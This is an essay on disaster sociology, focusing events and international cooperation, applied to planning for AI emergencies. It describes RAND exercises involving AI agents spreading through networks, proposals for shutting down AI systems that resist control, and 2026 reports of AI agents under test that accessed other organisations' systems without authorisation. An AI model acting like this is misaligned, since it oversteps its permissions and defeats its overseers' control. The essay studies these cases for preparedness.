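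Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) wrote *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* for the US civil defence agency, drawing on more than 100 disasters that the Disaster Research Center had studied in seven years. They complained that planners often imagined an ideal response and expected people to fit it. They thought a plan should instead start from what people usually do.

People in a town hit by disaster start work without waiting for instructions, so they mostly need what they can't provide themselves, such as earth-moving equipment and surgeons. Dynes and colleagues advised towns to list in advance where to find these, instead of calling for help of every kind. Dynes later cited studies in which up to 85 percent of evacuees preferred to stay with relatives and friends, so most people won't follow a plan that sends everyone to public shelters.

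They also wanted officials to warn the public early, in terms people could use. A forecast of 85-mile-an-hour winds means little to someone who doesn't know that such winds take roofs off. Saying that a flood will reach the steps of city hall is clearer than giving its height in feet.

Dynes and colleagues based their advice on authority on watching how towns organised themselves. After an earthquake in one large city, the mayor announced on the radio a meeting at three in the morning, about nine hours after the shock. Department heads, soldiers and relief workers came, as did people who belonged to no organisation but had made themselves useful. They told each other what they had seen and done and what was still wrong. The meeting had no legal standing, but the people there could speak for the city because they were doing the work. Dynes and colleagues concluded that nobody can impose a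 new structure on a stricken town, and that a plan should help organisations coordinate instead of putting one person in command.

Disaster sociologists thought a plan should set out principles and leave out most details, because people will improvise and the details soon go out of date. They thought an old plan could be worse than none because it makes a town feel ready when it may not be. They also valued an appropriate response above a fast one, and thought finding out what had happened was usually more important than acting at once.

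Their advice is weak for larger dangers because they told planners not to dwell on extreme cases. They thought a disaster with 10,000 casualties in one American community was so unlikely that imagining it would only paralyse people. Major disasters had recently killed about 200 Americans a year, but COVID-19 has since killed more than a million. They expected technological disasters, such as massive power failures, to become more common and to need far more than local planning, but they did not try to describe the wider planning.

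### Social ties and survival

Dynes later described a community's relationships as "social capital", a resource that often survives when buildings are destroyed. In *Building Resilience* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich tried to measure how much difference it makes by comparing neighbourhoods and villages after four disasters, from the Tokyo earthquake of 1923 to Hurricane Katrina. Tokyo districts where more people voted and joined demonstrations regained their population faster. These measures predicted recovery better than the amount of damage did.

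Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada then studied 133 municipalities in the part of Japan struck by the March 2011 tsunami. The share of residents who died ranged from zero to about 10 percent. The height of the wave explained part of this variation, but places with stronger social ties, which they judged from low crime rates, also had lower death rates. In many places the water arrived half an hour or more after the earthquake, which gave neighbours time to help people who couldn't walk uphill alone.

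Crime rates and voter turnout are rough measures of social ties, and a town with little crime may differ from others in other ways too. The studies are therefore better evidence that social ties predict survival than that they cause it. Strong ties also do not help everybody. In New Orleans, Aldrich found that the best-organised neighbourhoods were good at keeping out trailer parks for people who had lost their homes. In southern India after the 2004 tsunami, village councils won aid for their members but often left out Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. A government that relies on neighbours to help each other also needs to find the people they leave out.

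### Radiation and disease

The 2011 tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. The Japanese government had computer forecasts of where the radioactive material might drift but did not publish them promptly. Some residents of the town of Namie fled to a district under the plume. An adviser to the prime minister later said that officials had feared causing panic. Dynes and colleagues had warned against delaying for this reason almost forty years earlier.

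Two of their other principles also held. The plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, improvised by pumping seawater into a reactor and continued after his company told him to stop. Around 50 patients from hospitals and care homes died during the rushed evacuation or soon afterwards. A slower, better-equipped move would probably have been safer for them.

People's readiness to act can cause difficulty when they cannot see where the danger ends. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered about 3,400 people, but about 144,000 left. Leaving was a reasonable choice when the experts disagreed, but a plan for 3,400 evacuees would have had to handle more than 40 times that number.

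The sociologists' advice is harder to apply to infectious disease, because helping can spread it. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, many people caught the virus while nursing relatives or washing the dead. Some communities resisted the teams who came to take bodies away, and burials became safer where the teams let families and religious leaders take part. Helping without protective clothing and information was dangerous, but working with residents was still more effective than giving them orders.

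### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's pandemic plan before 2020 was for influenza, not a coronavirus. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), an influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In the register published in 2017, the government estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and a new infectious disease up to 100.

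Britain's pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick until a vaccine was ready. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs that did not work against the coronavirus, but no surgical gowns. It had no plan for mass testing or a lockdown, and it had not allowed for people passing on the virus without symptoms. In July 2024 the official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

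It was reasonable to put influenza first, because it had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century and Dynes and colleagues had told planners to prepare for what was most likely. But planners were wrong to treat it as almost the only danger. Large-scale testing, contact tracing, protective clothing and pay for people who had to stay at home would have been useful against both influenza and COVID-19. Some of the influenza planning did help, since officials based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on a bill they had drafted for influenza.

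South Korea did better at first, partly because a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a disease related to COVID-19, had led it to change its law to allow quick approval of new tests. But South Korea had also learned mainly from one disease, so its advantage was partly luck.

### An AI emergency and the seven conditions

Nobody has lived through a large AI catastrophe, so any account of one is partly guesswork. Many planners worry about "loss of control", in which people can no longer restrain a capable AI system that is acting on its own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which RAND, an American research organisation, had participants play senior officials advising the US president on such a case. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts.

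They learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, investigators traced the attack to AI agents, programs that can act without step-by-step instructions. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide for unknown reasons.

For a family in Los Angeles without water or power, most of Dynes and Quarantelli's seven conditions would hold. The damage would be obvious, the tasks would be urgent, and few people would be thinking beyond the next day. Neighbours would feel they were facing the same trouble. They could carry water upstairs, check on old people and direct traffic. Real software failures have also required work by people on the spot. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5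 million Windows computers around the world. Hospitals went back to paper, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The conditions for cooperating against the danger itself would be much weaker. People would see the power cuts but not their cause, and might blame an ordinary fault or a foreign attack. There might also be no single moment of impact. According to IST's *Q&A*, a newsletter from the Institute for Security and Technology, a loss of control would probably develop gradually at first.

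The danger also would not clearly come from outside. A company would have built the system, perhaps in the same country, and many residents might use it or work for firms that depend on it. The disaster would be more like the oil spill that divided Cordova than like a tornado. If people suspected a foreign government, the danger would seem external, but they would be uniting against another country.

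Participants in the RAND exercises disagreed most about what to do. Those who thought China was responsible treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. It would be very hard to prepare to fight China and work closely with it in the same week. Participants also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but did not know which ones, or whether the government could do it. They agreed on a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

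A shutdown would also weaken the sense of shared suffering, since a power cut is far worse for someone on a home ventilator than for most of their neighbours. The distinction between consensus and conflict crises fits such a case badly. Perhaps nobody would want the crisis to continue, but an AI system that resisted being stopped would prolong it much as an attacker would.

In two of the exercises, participants also discussed the public. They first worried about panic and later considered how people might protect themselves. Evidence from disasters suggests the second question is more useful. The exercises used a single scenario written by RAND, so they are weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, but better evidence that experienced officials had no plan to turn to.

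### Proposals for AI emergencies

Researchers had begun to fill this gap before the exercises. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, including loss of control, and borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, focuses on when to declare an emergency and finds no clear threshold for doing so. Companies' safety policies differ, and governments have no shared definition of loss of control or agreed list of warning signs. Companies do most of the testing themselves, and an AI system may behave differently in tests than in use. The study recommends a common definition, rules for when to escalate, regular drills and possibly compulsory reporting. During the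 1995 Chicago heat wave and the 2020 Covid outbreak in Britain, officials lost time partly because nothing forced them to treat a growing number of cases as an emergency. An agreed threshold would help prevent similar delays with AI, provided somebody can measure whether a system has crossed it.

California already requires large AI companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such reports are of little use unless the government receiving them can act on them.

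Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different government responses to accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, and to cases in which a system actively undermines human control. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. For a system that resists, he proposes deliberate steps that officials would keep in place until they were sure the threat was gone.

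| Severity | An accident | A system that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic off switches within one organisation | Closer monitoring and isolating the system |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns across a country | Cutting off networks and data centres, with help from other countries |
| Highest | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down power and industry |

Gruetzemacher argues that officials should take an emergency measure only when the incident is doing roughly as much harm as the measure would. Shutting off a region's power would cause something close to a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense, because neighbouring towns would lose power too. He therefore wants governments to stockpile food, protect medical supplies and strengthen power systems in advance, so that leaders would be willing to order a shutdown. But officials would need to know whether they were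 facing an accident or a system that resists control, a question much like the one the RAND participants could not answer. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection, which he acknowledges is a serious limitation.

Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different emergencies, instead of trying to predict one. They think this would avoid the mistake Britain made with influenza. It would also avoid the US government's mistake of concentrating on terrorism, the subject of 12 of the 15 scenarios in its national planning set. Their own 28 scenarios cover loss of control, seizures of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each scenario, raters judge whether an ability would help, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate how much good and harm it would do.

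The five researchers listed 65 abilities but had time to rate only 13 in their pilot, each at most twice. They judged that all but one of the 13 would need advance preparation. Governments could partly rely on existing institutions for biological and cyber emergencies, but much less for loss of control. In one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. The researchers rightly say these results are tentative, since they chose the scenarios and did the ratings themselves.

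If the results hold up, they qualify the sociologists' advice to expect improvisation. The captains who evacuated Manhattan in 2001 could improvise because they already had boats and knew how to use them, but officials cannot improvise technical access to a company's data centre, or the legal power to close it, in an afternoon. The pilot does support the sociologists' emphasis on coordination, which ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might have. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive steps: naming the institution that would lead in each kind of crisis, and checking that officials and AI companies already know whom to call.

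China already has an emergency system that it can apply to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the management of every emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI services, with ten kinds of incident and four levels of severity. Officials who have dealt with floods will recognise the procedure, which should save time. But the paper notes that the current rules mainly cover harmful content and security breaches, so they may be of little help in a catastrophe.

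Most of the other proposals are for governments and AI companies, but a school or hospital could act on some of those in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, by Tegan Maharaj, an AI researcher with a background in ecology. She proposes places that stay free of AI both online and offline, people who can still do essential work without it, a wider range of decision-makers, warning systems, drills and quarantine rules. She argues that off switches will not work without backups, because stopping a system that everyone depends on would be too disruptive for anyone to dare.

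A cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk supports Maharaj's point about backups. In June 2017 malicious software destroyed most of the company's computer network. Maersk recovered as quickly as it did partly because one copy of vital data survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. Maharaj's short talk gave no costs, but keeping staff in practice at work that machines normally do could be expensive.

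### When a response would come too late

Every plan described here assumes that somebody will be able to carry it out. Dynes and colleagues could treat planning as a continuous process because towns recover from floods and can prepare better for the next one. Some harms would leave no chance to recover. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and he offers no response plan for the impossible ones. Many participants in the RAND exercise thought the AI agents had spread so far that an effective response might already be nearly impossible. Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, than in emergency response, which they compare to fire escapes.

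A simple calculation with invented numbers supports putting prevention first. If there is a 2 percent chance of a serious loss of control, and one such event in four would be irreversible, the chance of irreversible harm is 0.5 percent. A perfect recovery plan would not change that figure, but preventive measures that halved the chance of losing control would cut it to 0.25 percent. If irreversible harm is far worse than any recoverable harm, even mediocre prevention is worth more than an excellent recovery plan.

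But quicker detection and containment could also make fewer events irreversible. Cutting the irreversible share from one in four to one in eight would lower the chance of irreversible harm as much as halving the number of events. So the argument applies more to plans that only help afterwards, such as food stocks, than to alarms, thresholds and tested ways to shut a system down. Even food stocks may help indirectly if they make leaders willing to order a shutdown in time.

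Response plans could also weaken prevention. A government that believes it can switch off a dangerous AI system may let companies take more risks when building one, much as an out-of-date plan makes a town feel ready for a disaster. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Incentives will probably favour response planning over prevention. A hospital that can work without AI benefits directly, and so does a country that protects its power supply, whatever other countries do. Holding back the development of a dangerous system, by contrast, is a public good, like cutting emissions. Governments are therefore likely to put more effort into response planning, even if they all agree that prevention matters more.

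## Whether a crisis leads governments to cooperate

Governments that neglect prevention might change their minds after a disaster. Many people who want international rules on AI expect this, and some think nothing else will work. Political scientists have studied the idea mainly through American laws, and have found that disasters reliably attract attention but lead to new policies much less often.

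### Focusing events

The term "focusing event" comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in a 1984 book why the US Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. He thought that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood mostly develop separately. A new law becomes possible when someone brings the three together during a brief opportunity, which he called a policy window. A disaster can open the window by drawing attention to the problem, but somebody must already have a solution, and politicians must be willing to adopt it. Kingdon called the people who keep a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

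Kingdon used his term loosely, and counted powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences as focusing events too. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster*, made it precise enough to test on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition of a "potential focusing event":

- It is sudden.
- It is fairly rare.
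- It does harm, or shows that harm could follow.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group of people.
- Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Defenders of the status quo usually try to keep a problem among specialists, but they have no time to do so when everyone learns of an event at once. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and mentioned spills by name. Oil companies' representatives appeared less often and talked about oil spills in general. After years of deadlock over oil spills, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

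The accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss it in Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the Exxon Valdez spill. Nuclear representatives argued that the plant's backup systems had worked.

### Why attention rarely becomes law

Most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, according to *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998). But in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper marked as work in progress, Birkland gave up part of his earlier theory. He had assumed that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer, but now thought that it usually leads to more explanations first.

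After two students shot 13 people dead at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, careless parents and neglected communities. Congress could do little about most of these. It cannot easily restrict entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby was too strong. In the end it funded school security and prevention programmes and introduced harsher penalties.

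Delay also helps people who oppose change. They can wait until the public loses interest and the costs of acting become clear, whereas supporters of change have to win quickly. The National Rifle Association, which opposes gun control, also argues that it is wrong to make laws in haste after a shooting.

When change does come quickly, it often consists of measures somebody already wanted. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism, less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so legislators had chosen their main remedies before anyone had officially established what went wrong.

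One event may not be enough to open a policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows opened only after several disasters. Kingdon noticed something similar when he interviewed transport experts over several years. They brought up air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within eight months of each other.

Birkland admits that his theory is retrospective, since he judges how much an event mattered by looking at the two years after it. He also points out that researchers tend to study fields in which disasters are common. International cooperation poses a further difficulty because a government that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, whereas a majority in Congress can outvote the defenders of the status quo.

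### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

Chernobyl is one of the best examples of a disaster that led governments to cooperate. Fallout had reached Sweden before the Soviet Union announced the accident, and no worldwide treaty required the Soviet government to warn anyone. On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, made a decision that led government experts to draft two agreements, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both four months later, on 26 September, and the Soviet Union signed them at once. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called four months unusually short.

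The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to report an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and endanger people in another state. The country must disclose details including the accident's time, location and nature, according to the IAEA. Under a second convention, on assistance, countries tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could send, but each decides for itself whether to answer a request, according to the IAEA's summary.

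This fits Kingdon's account well, because the solution was ready. The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so the experts drafting the conventions had something to start from.

The conventions also required little of countries. Sending a warning takes almost no effort, and every country with a nuclear neighbour gains from receiving one. As a contribution to a public good, it was so small that a country's own share of the benefit was reason enough to join. The notification convention needed only three states to accept it and took effect thirty days later, on 27 October, whereas the pandemic agreement needs 60. Most countries with working nuclear plants promised to follow the convention in the meantime. It did not cover nuclear weapons, but the five states that had them promised to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect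 a neighbour.

Making reactors safer would have cost much more, and governments moved slowly on it. In the week governments adopted the conventions, a panel of 12 experts reported that it was still unclear whether the Soviet Union had done enough to prevent another explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Questions Safety Steps at Soviet A-Plants* (1986). Governments did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear plant safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no penalties. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

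The duty to warn other countries of a nuclear accident has not always led to a warning. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. French investigators thought it came from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country reported one. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the convention that imposes the duty may not have applied, but a country can always claim that it doesn't apply.

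### The Chatham House argument

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply this kind of history to AI. They think binding international rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States and China each put national advantage first, companies know far more than regulators, and countries disagree about basic facts. A crisis might briefly weaken these obstacles, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for that moment, though they stress that they do not want a crisis.

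One study covers three earlier crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08. In that crisis, central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to keep banks from failing. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned an existing committee into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. Some of the new rules take effect automatically. For example, a bank whose score for size and connections passes a threshold is supervised more closely and must hold more capital. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis hurt them too.

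In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, locking their files for ransom. The attack disrupted more than a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led the British response, largely through informal contacts. The government later centralised its handling of cyberattacks.

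Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as the failure of cooperation to avoid repeating. The pandemic was worldwide and urgent, but governments argued about where the virus came from and which experts to believe, and they put their own citizens first.

They conclude that crises speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones, so successful cooperation depends heavily on institutions, expertise and monitoring already in place. They also expect more cooperation when a crisis harms all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, and people already trust the relevant experts.

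The claim about institutions is too strong if it means that they decide the outcome. The table compares the three crises with Chernobyl.

| Crisis | International body that already existed | What cooperation required | What followed between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | IAEA | Warning neighbours and considering requests for help | Two conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis | Basel Committee, Financial Stability Forum, G20 | Stricter rules for each country's own banks | Basel III and a stronger board |
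| WannaCry | UN expert group on how states should behave online | Giving up a useful weapon | Almost nothing new |
| COVID-19 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Giving up scarce masks and vaccines | Late vaccine sharing and an unfinished agreement |

A suitable body existed in every case, though the UN expert group could only make recommendations. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure over COVID-19 partly to the WHO's lack of enforcement power. But the IAEA could not punish a country that concealed an accident either, and the WHO had coordinated the eradication of smallpox. What governments had to give up explains the differences better. Even rival governments benefit from exchanging warnings, and a country has its own reasons to want sound banks.

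WannaCry is the weakest of the three cases for international cooperation, as Wilkinson and colleagues partly acknowledge. They say it produced little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction, but also that it helped to clarify which attacks are unacceptable. The UN had already set out norms on this in 2015, two years before the attack. In June 2017, a month after WannaCry, the UN expert group broke up without agreeing on a report, and a more destructive attack, which crippled Maersk, spread around the world. Investigators linked WannaCry to North Korea, so it was a conflict crisis. A government that launches such attacks will not want to help prevent them.

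The financial crisis also fits their conditions less neatly than they suggest. They write that all major economies faced bank failures at once, but China's banks did not fail, and its economy grew by about 9 percent in 2009. China cooperated anyway because its exports had collapsed. The opportunity to cooperate did not last in this case either. Regulators finished the last part of Basel III in 2017, and the United States had still not put it into force eight years later.

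Four cases are too few to settle the question, and existing institutions surely helped in some of them. The IAEA could call a meeting within weeks because it already had a board, a staff and a list of members. This supports the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues that governments draft treaties in advance and give public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also recommend direct lines between rival governments, like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963.

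Their example of a draft that was ready in time is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs but also warm the climate. But no disaster created the opportunity for it. The presidents of the United States and China had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, and the other governments negotiated for years. So a draft can also be useful when rivals reach an agreement without a crisis.

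### The AI incidents of 2026

Four months after Wilkinson and colleagues published their argument, several incidents began to test it. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had done the same to three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

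These events match only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden and showed that worse could follow, but, as at Three Mile Island, few outsiders could see any harm. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest incident about three months later, from Anthropic itself. But several incidents came close together, which in Kingdon's account makes it harder to dismiss any one as a fluke.

The companies reacted first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. By 3 September OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run and begun releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. After further incidents that month, it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release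 of Astra's successor. These pauses must have cost money, but each company decided for itself when to pause and resume.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an understanding within the industry about how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

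A company can admit evaluators on its own and lose little. But if it slows down alone, its rivals may overtake it, so Amodei's second step is a prisoner's dilemma like the one countries face over emissions. This may also explain why OpenAI called for compulsory national rules on 9 September, whereas oil companies kept quiet after the Exxon Valdez spill. Rules that bind everyone would remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone. They might also suit a large company better than small competitors that cannot afford to comply.

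Governments did less than the companies. By mid-September President Trump had rejected legal guardrails for AI, according to Axios. On 25 September, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. Four days after the announcement, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee AI, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

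The incident channel is close to what governments agreed after Chernobyl, and it requires similarly little of its participants. It also resembles the direct lines that Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended in March. But the notification convention was a treaty open to any state, while the channel is an arrangement between two governments that did not even use the same name for their talks.

The incidents may not have caused all of this. Trump and Xi were also negotiating over trade, and American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI as early as May 2024. Axios reported that a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of the AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. This fits Birkland's view that events often accelerate what was already under way. He also looked for effects over two years, so a few months is too short to tell whether binding rules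 will follow.

### The case against waiting

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, think it reckless to wait for a crisis. Writing on 6 July, just before the Hugging Face incident, they argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) that building safeguards before a disaster is nearly always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help poorer governments to regulate, but would not license every model. A group of willing countries could start it, so that neither the United States nor China could hold it up.

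Chesterman and Hall disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues less than it first appears. In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best and also want governments to build institutions now. The two groups differ over whether governments will do so without a shock. Chesterman and Hall rely on growing public worry, which they call a resource that will not last if nobody uses it. Their proposed agency could do useful work without the United States and China, as the IAEA's guidelines did before 1986. But it could not restrain the companies that build the most powerful systems, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The Montreal Protocol began with countries that accounted for two thirds of global CFC consumption, while a coalition of middle powers would start with a far smaller share of AI development.

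Crises can also set governments against each other. In June 1914 a Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo, and within six weeks most of the great powers of Europe were at war. A government might just as easily blame a rival for an AI disaster, particularly if nobody knew at first who was responsible. In the RAND exercises, the participants who suspected China treated the attack as an act of war.

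The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the best evidence on the other side. Although it was a conflict crisis, within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so here too a solution was already available. The crisis had also frightened their leaders without doing much damage, which made it easier to compromise. People draw lessons from such near misses partly because they survived them, and the next one may not end as well.

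The first serious harm might also be too large to learn from. Birkland's theory assumes a legislature will still exist to hold hearings, but some losses of control over AI might be irreversible. An event can therefore be too small to move governments or too large for them to recover from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each serious incident had a one in ten chance of being irreversible and that governments acted only after five. The chance that none of the five was irreversible would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If governments acted after two, it would be 81 percent.

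Governments can improve these odds by learning from incidents that do little harm, and DeLeo and colleagues found examples in public health. When cases of a disease build up slowly, officials may have time to prepare. The bird flu outbreaks of the 2000s led American policymakers to revise the liability laws for vaccines, although no pandemic followed. COVID-19, by contrast, arrived fast and stayed. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, one of them worth about $2 trillion. These laws dealt with the immediate damage but did little to prevent another pandemic.

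Aviation shows that a near miss can teach a useful lesson, but that the lesson may not reach everyone who needs it. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after misreading the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened a confidential system, run by NASA, through which pilots and controllers from any company can report mistakes that did no damage.
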